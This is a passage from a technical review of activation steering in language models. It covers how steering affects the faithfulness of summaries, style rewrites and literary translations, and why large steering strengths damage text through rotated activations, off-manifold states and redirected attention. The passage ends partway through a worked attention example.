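One short conversation is unlikely to support both steered descriptions. All three summaries would pass a check limited to names, numbers and events, so claims about feelings and motives need checking too.

### The effect of model size

Braun and colleagues found that larger models' summaries stayed more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged those of smaller models. The researchers suggest that additional layers help a model absorb the change, but they did not test this explanation.

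The human counts support the difference only for Llama 1B and 8B, since the study has no equivalent counts for its 27-, 32- or 70-billion-parameter models. Llama 8B made fewer errors than Llama 1B at every setting, but its errors rose about as steeply in relative terms. Under sentiment steering, contradictions rose from 4 to 9 or 10 on Llama 1B and from 1 to 3 or 4 on Llama 8B.

Steering is also less necessary on larger models, where it gave about as much control as prompting. On small models, it generally gave more. For example, prompting for a topic did not work on Llama 1B but did on the 3B and 8B versions. It also had little effect on summary quality.

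### Combining steering with a prompt

Combining steering with prompting can reduce the steering strength needed. Braun and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged the property at positive strengths and one that discouraged it at negative strengths. On Gemma 12B, this combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 and −0.5 at strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Steering alone needed a strength of roughly 1.5 in either direction for a similar effect.

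At any given strength, the combination damages summaries more than steering alone, but it gives the same amount of control at a lower strength. The researchers therefore consider it the best compromise, provided the strength stays moderate.

An instruction can include limits that a steering vector lacks. One of the prompts for positive summaries included the phrase "favorable details presented in the article". A model may ignore the restriction to details in the article, but a sentiment vector doesn't contain that restriction.

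The researchers did not count contradictions for the combined method, and one of their examples is a reason for caution. Llama 8B summarised an article about a French restaurant's burger named after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. With a prompt and a steering strength of −1, the summary described the burger as "a cynical attempt to capitalize" on his fame and predicted that it would put off many diners. With a strength of 1, the summary predicted that the burger would "remain a culinary icon for years to come". The neutral summary contains neither prediction, but both steered summaries present these opinions as if they came from the article.

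### Steering only below a threshold

Another option is to stop steering whenever the activation already shows enough of the property. At each generated token, Braun and colleagues measured how far the activation lay along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one. With m for the average activation on negative examples and v for the difference of means, this position is:

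p = ((h − m) · v) / (v · v)

The average negative example has p = 0 and the average positive example has p = 1. The researchers added the vector only when p was at most 1.

In the earlier example about formal letters, m = (1, 0.5, 1) and v = (2, 1, 2). For h = (1, 1, 0), p = −1.5 / 9 = −0.17, so the program adds the vector. For h = (3, 2, 3), p = 9.5 / 9 = 1.06, so it leaves the activation unchanged.

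They tested this rule on Gemma 4B at a strength of 1. The table gives the change in each score compared with steering every token:

| Source texts | Property | Change in intended effect | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Sentiment | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Conversations | Readability | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| News | Sentiment | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| News | Readability | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Scientific papers | Sentiment | −0.09 | −0.10 |
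| Scientific papers | Readability | −0.41 | −0.08 |

The threshold reduced damage in every row but usually weakened the intended effect. Sentiment steering on conversations was the only case with no loss of control. Many of the results varied widely. For sentiment on news, the reported spread was 0.3 around the loss of 0.12.

Lowering the strength for every token would also reduce both control and damage. Testing whether the threshold does better would require comparing the two approaches at the same average sentiment or readability. The rule also ignores the source. It stops steering when an activation looks positive enough, even if the model is inventing good news, and it keeps steering even when the source contains nothing positive.

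### What later studies measured

Later work on steered summaries has often measured style and general quality. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for a wide range of writing preferences, such as bullet points, rhyme and archaic language. They tested each vector on general questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and chose the steering strength that gave the strongest style while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they wrote summaries and emails.

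Many styles were weaker in the new tasks, and more of them weakened in summaries than in emails, but the tweet style became much stronger. A steering strength chosen on ordinary questions can therefore be too low or too high for summaries. Combining styles was even harder, and with four at once, most methods of combining vectors produced little or no sign of the requested styles.

Their judges scored style and coherence, so a fluent summary with an invented fact could score well on both. Some styles also make additions more likely. A summary written as a screenplay, for instance, may need settings and dialogue that the source does not contain.

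*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* comes closer to testing faithfulness, because its judge compares steered summaries of social media posts with the original posts. But the judge gives one score from 0 to 2 for overall quality, which does not separate unsupported claims from omissions or awkward writing. Yang and colleagues compare steering methods on 15 measures, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but a model can do well on that test and still misreport a document.

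### Testing steered summaries

Someone who plans to use steered summaries can measure faithfulness directly:

1. Summarise the same documents without steering and at each strength under consideration. Include documents that conflict with the steering direction, such as bad news for a positive vector, because invention is most likely there.
2. Split every summary into claims, including claims about feelings, motives and causes. Have a separate model label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral.
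3. Record the share of summaries with at least one contradicted claim, and separately the share with at least one unsupported claim.
4. List the main facts of each source and check whether the summary contains them with the same degree of certainty.
5. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, including claims that it accepted.

About 100 documents are a reasonable minimum for testing whether steering makes summaries contradict their sources more often. The counts for Llama 8B suggest that steering might raise the share of summaries with a contradiction from 4% to 16%. With 100 summaries at each setting, a test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting smaller increases requires many more documents.

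## Steered rewriting and translation: style against meaning

A rewrite, or a translation in a particular translator's style, has to change how a text sounds without changing its meaning. These two demands conflict because the safest way to keep every detail is to leave the wording alone.

Suppose a model has to make the sentence "The council rejected the bridge plan on Tuesday" more casual:

| Output | Casual style | Same meaning |
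|---|---|---|
| "The council rejected the bridge plan on Tuesday" | No | Yes |
| "so the council said no to that bridge on Tuesday lol" | Yes | Yes |
| "so the council said yes to that bridge on Tuesday lol" | Yes | No |

The first output would rank highest if only meaning were scored, and a style score alone could not distinguish the second from the third. Studies of style transfer therefore usually report scores for style, meaning and fluency, as *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) explains.

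The usual score for meaning preservation is the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the source and the rewrite. A sentence embedding is a single list of numbers that a network computes from a text. An exact copy scores 1, so copying inflates the average. If a model copies half of its inputs and its real rewrites average 0.6, its overall average is 0.8. A model that rewrites every input and averages 0.75 looks worse, although its rewrites are closer to their sources.

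Rewriting systems often copy the source. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that every system it tested shared more wording with the source than human rewrites did. Researchers can account for this by reporting the share of copied outputs and computing the meaning score without them.

### Early attempts

In their 2022 experiments on reviews, Subramani and colleagues started with the vector that made GPT-2 reproduce a sentence. To make the sentence more positive, they added the difference between the average vector for 100 positive sentences and the average for 100 negative ones. They subtracted this difference to make the sentence more negative. They then measured the change in sentiment and the overlap in wording with the original.

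The model copied "the desserts were very bland" at steering strengths of 0.5 and 1, but wrote "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Steering performed about as well as some models built to change sentiment, though methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. But changing sentiment is a poor test of whether steering preserves meaning, since turning "bland" into "tasty" reverses the reviewer's claim.

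Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, tried to stop models from copying the input when asked to change its style. When they asked Llama 3 8B to make polite text impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. They looked for neurons, the individual numbers inside a feedforward layer, that were strongly active on text in the original style but not on text in the target style, and set them to zero.

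For polite text, this raised style accuracy from 14.8% to 19.4%, but also raised perplexity from 92 to 105. The researchers then adjusted the token probabilities by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of a slightly earlier layer. With both changes, style accuracy reached 23.3% and perplexity fell to 83. Similarity to the source dropped from 0.89 to 0.82, probably in part because the model copied less of the source text.

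In one of the paper's examples, the method also changed the meaning. It turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?" The new sentence is more polite, but it no longer mentions the heat and changes who will open the window. The unmodified model only added "please".

### One vector for each aspect of an author's style

An author's style is harder to capture than politeness because it combines several habits. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, build a separate vector for each aspect of the style, using only a sample of the author's writing:

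1. For one aspect, such as tone, the model writes four versions of the sample with the opposite quality, for example calm instead of angry.
2. The average activation on these versions, subtracted from the average activation on the sample, gives a vector for that aspect.
3. After repeating this for the other aspects, the researchers merge the vectors into one.
4. They add the merged vector at a range of middle layers while the model rewrites the source text.

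The sample and its altered versions have roughly the same content, so the subtraction should remove most of the topic. The researchers tried seven aspects and kept the four that worked best together: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

Changing only one aspect of a text is difficult. GPT-4.1 rated tone as the most changed aspect in 94% of the versions meant to alter tone, but rated structure as the most changed in only 26% of those meant to alter structure. Reorganising a text tends to change its tone and sentences as well.

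**Merging the vectors.** The aspect vectors have a large shared component. Once the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. A plain average keeps the shared component but lets some of the differences cancel out. The merging method reduces this by giving each entry of each vector its own weight:

weight = the entry's share of the total size at that position + the vector's cosine similarity to the others

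Suppose the vectors are (3, 2) for tone and (3, −1) for structure. Their first entries match, and their second entries have opposite signs. Their average is (3, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is 0.61. Each entry's weight is its share of the total size at that position plus the cosine similarity. The first entries each have half of the total, so both get a weight of 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11. The second entries get 0.67 + 0.61 = 1.28 and 0.33 + 0.61 = 0.95. Adding the weighted vectors gives about (6.7, 1.6). The second entry is now 24% of the first, compared with 17% in the plain average, so the weighted sum preserves more of the difference between the vectors. The full method also discards the less important half of the entries.

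Merging the vectors helped modestly. On Llama 3.2 3B, the merged vector scored 0.485 for style and 0.694 for meaning, while a plain average of the same four vectors scored 0.442 and 0.659. The vector for figurative language alone scored 0.463 and 0.685, nearly as high as the merged vector.

**Finding a strength for each input.** The program rejects an output if it ends in a loop or reaches the length limit with no sign of stopping. It scores the remaining outputs by this formula:

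score = strength × output length / (1 + collapse penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered model's token probabilities move away from those of the unsteered model or concentrate on a few tokens. For each input, the search starts from the average of the strengths it chose earlier. For example, if it starts at 0.5 and the output is acceptable, the program tries 0.55, then 0.6, and so on until an output fails. It then searches more finely around the last acceptable strength. If the first output fails, the program tries lower strengths instead.

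No part of this score directly compares the output with the source. A fluent rewrite that reversed one fact could pass, especially since the formula gives higher scores for stronger steering.

The table compares the search with fixed strengths on Llama 3.2 3B. StyleCAV and LUAR are networks that embed a text's style, and their scores measure how similar that style is to the author's sample. The SBERT score uses sentence embeddings to compare meaning. The entailment score measures whether the source and the rewrite each follow from the other.

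| Strength | Style (StyleCAV) | Style (LUAR) | Meaning (SBERT) | Meaning (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Chosen for each input | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

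Raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.4 improves StyleCAV by 0.14 and loses little meaning. The next increase loses three times as much meaning for a smaller gain in style. Beyond 0.5, StyleCAV and both meaning scores fall. LUAR keeps rising up to 0.9, where the rewrite has lost most of its connection to the source, so choosing the strength by LUAR alone would lead to the worst setting in the table.

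The search gives a higher StyleCAV score than any fixed strength and preserves about as much meaning as a fixed strength of 0.6. On LUAR, it scores below fixed strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, though these lose more of the meaning. A fixed strength of 0.4 is still better for users who care more about meaning.

An older steering method, from *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024), provides a cleaner test of the search. On Qwen3 4B, replacing a fixed strength of 0.5 with the search raised this method's meaning score from 0.485 to 0.720 and barely changed its style score. The fixed strength of 0.5 was evidently too high for many inputs.

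### Comparison with prompting and a trained model

Tran and colleagues compared their method with seven others. This table shows the results for Reddit posts. Every method used Qwen3 4B except TinyStyler, which is a smaller model trained for style transfer. The style scores here run from 0 to 1, and unrelated styles score 0.5. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score between the output and the author's sample, and length is the output's length divided by the source's.

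| Method | Style (LUAR) | Style (StyleCAV) | Meaning (SBERT) | Overlap with sample | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the author's sample | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with style descriptions (STYLL) | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| Prompt with an analysis of register (RG) | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Prompt with an analysis of each aspect | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
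| Konen and colleagues' vectors | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| Single contrastive vector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| Separate aspects, merged | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt has the highest LUAR score, but an overlap of 0.411 means the model was copying the author's sample rather than the source text. Copying the sample produces excellent style scores but poor meaning scores.

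The comparison also favors TinyStyler because its outputs are over four times the source's length, and a longer text gives the style networks more to match. TinyStyler uses StyleCAV embeddings to write its outputs, which may raise its StyleCAV score. The aspect method's scores are easier to trust because its outputs stay close to the source's length and share little wording with the sample.

The aspect method is slightly better than the single contrastive vector on style and clearly better on meaning. It keeps more of the meaning than TinyStyler but has a lower StyleCAV score. People compared the aspect method with TinyStyler on 70 short examples and chose the aspect method in 61.6% of the judgments that were not ties. GPT-4.1 chose it even more often, but was instructed to judge only style, so its choices are not evidence about meaning.

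### Different vectors with similar results

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a good style vector doesn't have to match a single direction that corresponds to an author's style. Qwen3 4B wrote abstracts for scientific papers from outlines, in the style of an author known from three other abstracts. This is not quite rewriting, because the model never saw the original abstract.

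One vector came from subtracting the activations on the model's own neutral abstracts from those on the author's abstracts for the same papers. A network trained to predict a vector directly from the three examples produced the other. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.04. Yet a classifier attributed similar shares of the steered abstracts to the right author, 34.5% with the first vector and 35.0% with the second.

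The result is weaker than it sounds because the classifier already got 31.0% right without steering, as authors tend to write about their own topics. Of the 203 test abstracts, it attributed about 63 correctly without steering and 70 and 71 with it. Two unrelated vectors could easily have similar scores if neither has much effect. On 328 authors that none of the trained components had seen, accuracy was 22.9% without steering, 26.2% with the first vector and 28.4% with the second. The first vector's gain was about the same as before, and the second's was a little larger.

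Popp and colleagues also did not test whether a vector for one author works better for that author than for others. Both vectors might just make the text sound less like a language model. Even so, a vector's similarity to another vector is a poor guide to how well it works, so the outputs need testing.

### Translating in a particular translator's style

Literary translation is a useful test because two professionals can translate the same paragraph differently and both be faithful to it. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) used seven novels in different languages, each with two human translations into English. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the two translators from each other and from machine translation, with an average accuracy of 86%.

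The researchers then tried to make three models translate like one of the humans, given 20 examples of that translator's work. They compared several methods:

- **Examples in the prompt.** The model saw the 20 translations before the new paragraph.
- **Activation addition.** The vector was the difference between average activations on prompts with the translator's examples and on prompts with machine translations.
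- **Sparse autoencoder steering.** The researchers found the features that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They raised those associated with the translator to their usual level and lowered those associated with the contrasting translations.

They measured translation quality with COMET. COMET encodes the source, the output and a reference translation as embeddings, and a network predicts a quality score from all three (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations.

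In the table, style is the average probability the classifier assigned to the target translator. The autoencoder figures come from the version that used machine translations as the contrast.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: style | COMET | Gemma 2 9B: style | COMET | Llama 3.1 8B: style | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
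| Activation addition | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Activation addition more than doubled the style score on Gemma 2 2B and lowered COMET by 0.02. Sparse autoencoder steering did better on both measures. But putting the examples in the prompt came close on every model, and no method made the translations reliably resemble the target translator's.

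The comparison between the two steering methods is not entirely fair. Scalena and colleagues ran a full sweep of steering strengths for the autoencoder method on Gemma 2 2B, but used a fixed strength of 2 from earlier research for activation addition. On Llama, where an autoencoder was available for only one layer, activation addition had the higher style score.

Autoencoder steering had almost no effect on COMET scores at moderate strengths, but the scores fell sharply from a strength of about 10. At much higher strengths, the classifiers labelled nearly all outputs in some languages as human, although the text had become nonsense. At a strength of 150, one translation of a judge's remark about bail contained "callers callers callers" and "goodness goodness goodness". The classifier labelled it as the target translator's work, but its COMET score was 0.23, compared with 0.79 for the plain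 translation.

The likely reason is that the classifier has only three labels, two for the human translators and one for machine translation. It was not trained on broken text, and this text does not resemble normal machine translation. It also did not have access to the source. Checking for collapsed outputs before running the classifier would prevent this error.

### When style costs meaning

How much meaning is lost when steering for style depends heavily on the model. For tweets, Tran and colleagues found that switching from a single vector to separate aspects on Llama 3.2 3B raised the StyleCAV score from 0.567 to 0.763 but lowered the meaning score from 0.704 to 0.551. On Qwen3 4B, the aspect method reached almost the same style score, 0.756, with a meaning score of 0.748, so it is possible to reach a similar style score while keeping much more of the meaning than Llama did.

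Steering a single, simple attribute does not always preserve more of the meaning. When Llama rewrote informal text as formal, using separate aspects instead of a single vector barely raised the style score, from 0.563 to 0.568, and lowered the meaning score from 0.588 to 0.497. Qwen kept more of the meaning, with a meaning score of 0.732 and a style score of 0.627.

The target style also affects how much of the meaning is preserved. One Reddit post argued that a footballer, Rooney, was not for sale because his manager still had plans for him. The steered version kept the first half and replaced the reason with "lol no u r soooo wrong lol". The sample of the target author's writing consisted of short reactions, a style that leaves little room for reasons. A style that only calls for different words, such as a translator's preference for "declared" over "said", can preserve all the facts.

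The trade-off between style and meaning is therefore severe when the style conflicts with the content, as when a bad review is steered towards positive sentiment, or when the style favours leaving out information. It is also severe when steering is increased beyond the strength at which style stops improving. It is slight when the style concerns wording and the steering is moderate, at least on models that can rewrite well without steering. However, many of the measurements behind this conclusion are similarity scores, which can miss small changes to the text that greatly alter its meaning.

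### Can a similarity score detect a changed fact?

Sentence embeddings detect a text that has drifted far from its source, but they do not reliably detect a single changed fact. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of more than 8,000 source texts with a near-copy containing a single error, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and with a faithful rewrite in a different style. The embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity of 0.99 and the faithful rewrites 0.83. It scored the near-copy higher in 99.58% of cases.

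The rewrites were about five times as long as the sources, which accounts for part of the difference. But the wrong text still scored higher on average among the quarter of rewrites that added the least length. Training the model to prioritize facts over style raised its success rate from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

Tests like this can make embeddings look worse at representing negation than they are. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that reversing a statement usually takes one extra word, while restating it faithfully replaces many. A test that pairs the two therefore partly measures shared wording. Steered rewriting creates the same situation, however, because a good rewrite changes many words and a bad one may change only a word that is essential to the meaning.

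Valid changes of style also lower the score. Lai and colleagues give the example of "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused.", which have a similarity of only 0.447. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) therefore argues that a measure of preserved content must account for the intended change in style.

COMET has a different weakness, because its score depends far more on the reference than on the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) kept good translations fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For Chinese to English, the wrong source lowered COMET from 0.893 to 0.853, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.429.

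This matters for the literary study, because its reference was the target translator's own version. Steering towards that translator's wording could raise COMET even if the translation became no more accurate. In one passage from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a Chinese novel, a picture shows a bow with a citron hanging from it, beside a four-line poem. Gemma 2 2B produced these two translations in the style of the same translator:

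| Method | Object on the bow | Poem | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | Incense sticks | Second half missing | 0.65 |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | Citron | All four lines present | 0.65 |

The COMET score does not show that the first translation has the wrong object and half a poem. This is a single passage, but other tests found similar weaknesses. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reported that COMET was less sensitive to changed numbers and names than to changed nouns. Names are still a problem for newer metrics. In *REBEAL* (2026), two of the best, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, scored translations with swapped names above the correct versions in 27% and 23% of cases, respectively.

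Similarity scores and COMET are therefore useful for finding the strength at which a rewrite or translation drifts far from the meaning of its source. Below that strength, it is safer to check each claim against the source, as with summaries, and to look for both missing and added claims. Names, numbers and negations are worth checking separately in every output. For translations, this check has to use the original text, because the reference translation may contain its own errors or choices.

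## Why steering damages text and loosens its tie to the source

Steering damages text in at least two ways. It moves activations outside the range the model normally produces, so later layers process them less well. It also redirects attention, so the model may make less use of the tokens it needs, including those in the source text. In addition, the steering vector may also carry unwanted properties from the examples used to build it.

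There is strong evidence that large changes to activations raise perplexity, and that steering the attention calculation itself harms reasoning by redirecting attention. Researchers don't yet know whether redirected attention also causes the invented facts in steered summaries.

### Length and direction

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its length and its direction. The direction matters more to the next layer, because most current transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each attention and feedforward step. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows that adding a vector and then rescaling has the same effect as rotating the activation towards that vector.

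Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. If the vector has a length of 50, the new activation has a length of √(100² + 50²) = 111.8. Rescaling it to 100 shrinks the original content to 100 / 111.8 = 89% of its previous size. A longer vector leaves less:

| Length of added vector | New length | Rotation | Share of original content | Share of steering direction |
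|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 224 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The two shares add up to more than 1 because they are the sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is 1.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the effects of the length and direction of activations in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For sentiment in short film reviews, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was 92.5% accurate with full activations, 92.4% accurate with activations scaled to the same length, and 53.4% accurate with only the length, which is close to guessing. Results were similar for the other models and properties, so the direction contains nearly all the information about these properties.

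The researchers then rotated activations at every token, at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, until the steering direction made up a chosen share of each activation. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table shows averages across models and datasets. The gain is the percentage-point change in the target property, and the second column applies to content perpendicular to the steering direction.

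| Share of steering direction | Share of other content | Gain | Perplexity relative to no steering | The same, with activations 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Raising the share from 0.3 to 0.5 adds less than one percentage point to the gain but more than quadruples perplexity. At 0.7, the gain shrinks and the model can barely predict ordinary text.

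Dilution of the original content cannot easily explain such a steep rise in perplexity. At a share of 0.7, the activation still keeps 71% of its other content, but perplexity is 152 times its normal level. The later layers must be responding badly to the new direction itself.

Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity rose more than the average model's, reaching 453 times normal at a share of 0.7. Braun and colleagues, however, found that larger models' summaries degraded less. They compared models at the same steering strength, which may rotate a larger model's activations less.

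**The effect of length.** Making the activations 20% longer nearly halved perplexity at a share of 0.7 and barely changed the target property. The researchers suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. Another possible explanation is that the extra length dilutes any errors that later layers make in response to an unusual activation. Because of rescaling, the next attention or feedforward step receives the same direction at either length and computes the same addition, but that addition changes a longer activation less.

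Restoring activations to their original length after ordinary activation addition made little difference, so preserving their length is not a reliable way to protect the text.

Rotating every activation by the same angle raised perplexity much more than adding the same vector to every activation, even when both methods gave the steering direction the same average share. Addition rotates long activations less than short ones. For example, a vector of length 50 rotates an activation of length 100 by 27°, but an activation of length 500 by only 6°. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token has an unusually long activation and often receives much of the attention from other tokens. Addition leaves this activation almost unchanged, which may be part of the reason it did less harm.

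In a smaller test, the researchers kept each activation's length and its share of the steering direction fixed, and rotated only the remaining content by about 11°. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average. It rose most when the rotation was along directions in which activations normally vary a lot, probably because these directions carry information the model uses. A steering vector that also disturbs this content can therefore do more damage than you would expect from its effect on the target property.

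### Activations outside the normal range

A model's layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers produce during training. These occupy only a small part of the space of possible activations, so a steered activation can be unlike anything the later layers have learned to handle.

Xu and colleagues based their formula for the breakdown at high strengths on this idea. They did not locate the normal region or measure distances from it, so the formula's close fit is only indirect evidence for the idea.

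They also fine-tuned some of the model's weights and multiplied the weight change by increasing amounts. The preference and utility curves had much the same shape as with steering, which suggests that the damage comes from moving activations too far, regardless of the method.

Two other studies found that the normal region for simple, ordered concepts was curved. If the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a ring, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside, where no day lies. Activation addition follows such a line.

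*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to normal activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve moved the answers smoothly from one concept to the next and kept the model's output probabilities close to natural ones. Straight-line steering produced outputs far from natural ones.

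*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) took a model predicting numbers that followed a bell curve and steered it from a curve centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. When the centre reached 500, the predictions were spread too widely, even though the curves centred on 300 and 700 had the same spread.

These experiments show that pushing activations out of their normal region can distort the output even when the vector points at the right target. It is less clear whether properties such as formality or sentiment follow similar curves.

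### How later layers correct small changes

Weak steering often leaves text fluent, partly because later layers can undo small changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a related effect called self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an activation at an early layer without changing its length, then measured how much the activation near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle.

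They then compared single steering directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, with mixtures of the two. In all six models they tested, a mixture usually had to be pushed further than a single direction to have the same effect. Their formula implies that an equal mixture of a typical pair has to be pushed about 5% further. Random directions showed almost no such difference, so the correction seems slightly weaker along directions that represent a concept.

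Steering has no effect if later layers remove the whole change. A useful strength is large enough for some of the change to survive their correction, but small enough for them to process the result. In one example, rotating the activations of Gemma 2 9B by 30° towards poverty made it continue "The other day I met someone who" with a readable story about a person who couldn't afford food.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the space of activations as a set of neighbouring basins. They moved activations around a circle, passed each point through several layers, and checked whether neighbouring points came out closer together or further apart. Points close to an activation from real text moved closer together. Between two such activations there was usually a boundary where neighbouring points moved further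 apart.

Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and overall spread as real ones generally had no boundary between them. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, they behaved more like real ones, which suggests that the layers were moving them towards the normal region.

On this account, steering moves an activation from one basin to another, and it can fail by stopping short or going too far. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They chose a separate steering strength for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the results for the most probable next token on 10,000 tokens of general web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

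| How the researchers chose the strength | Chinese tokens | Tokens in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed strength, not tuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One fixed strength, tuned on other examples | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| A strength for each token, based on its basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| The best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The method improves on a tuned strength by a small but statistically significant amount, and it did not use the correct answers to choose the strength. This is evidence that the basins affect what the model writes and are not just a pattern in the measurements.

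Studies using different methods on several model families provide good evidence that later layers reduce small changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that this may be general robustness rather than a dedicated error-correcting mechanism, but the practical effect is the same. The evidence that large changes damage text because this correction fails is less direct. Perplexity rises steeply with larger rotations, which fits the explanation, but neither study measured the fluency of long outputs at increasing steering strengths, and no experiment covered here traces damaged text back to a failed correction.

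### How errors build up

Because a model continues from its own output, one bad token can lead to others. Attention in later layers also uses the altered activations of earlier tokens, so steering can affect later words even when it leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

Steering one token can affect later tokens. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "Why is the sky blue?" and steered only the first token of the reply into the basin for refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the following tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin too, even though they were not steered.

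Longer outputs are more likely to contain an error. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of starting a failure from which the text never recovers. The chance of at least one such failure in N tokens is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or 26% for 30 tokens, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In practice the chance varies from token to token, but the calculation shows why tests on short outputs can underestimate how often longer outputs fail.

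The same process can turn one wrong word in a summary into a false account. After writing that Finnair "was praised", a model is likely to continue with a reason for the praise, even though the source contains none.

### How steering redirects attention

A model uses its source text through attention, so weaker attention to the source can make a summary less faithful even if every sentence is fluent. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) worked out how one form of steering changes attention.

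Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q. For each token it can attend to, it computes a key, k, and a value, v. The score for token j is:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head sums the values using those weights.

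Query steering adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to the query. The new score is:

s′ⱼ = ((q + λr) · kⱼ) / √d = sⱼ + λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The difference between the scores of tokens j and m changes by:

λ r · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d

Steering therefore moves attention from one token to another whenever r is not perpendicular to the difference between their keys.

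Suppose a head has the query (1, 0) and can attend to one important token in the source and two less relevant ones. Steering adds (0, 1) to the query. Leaving out the division by √d, the scores and weights are:

| Token | Key | Score | Attention | Steered score | Steered attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
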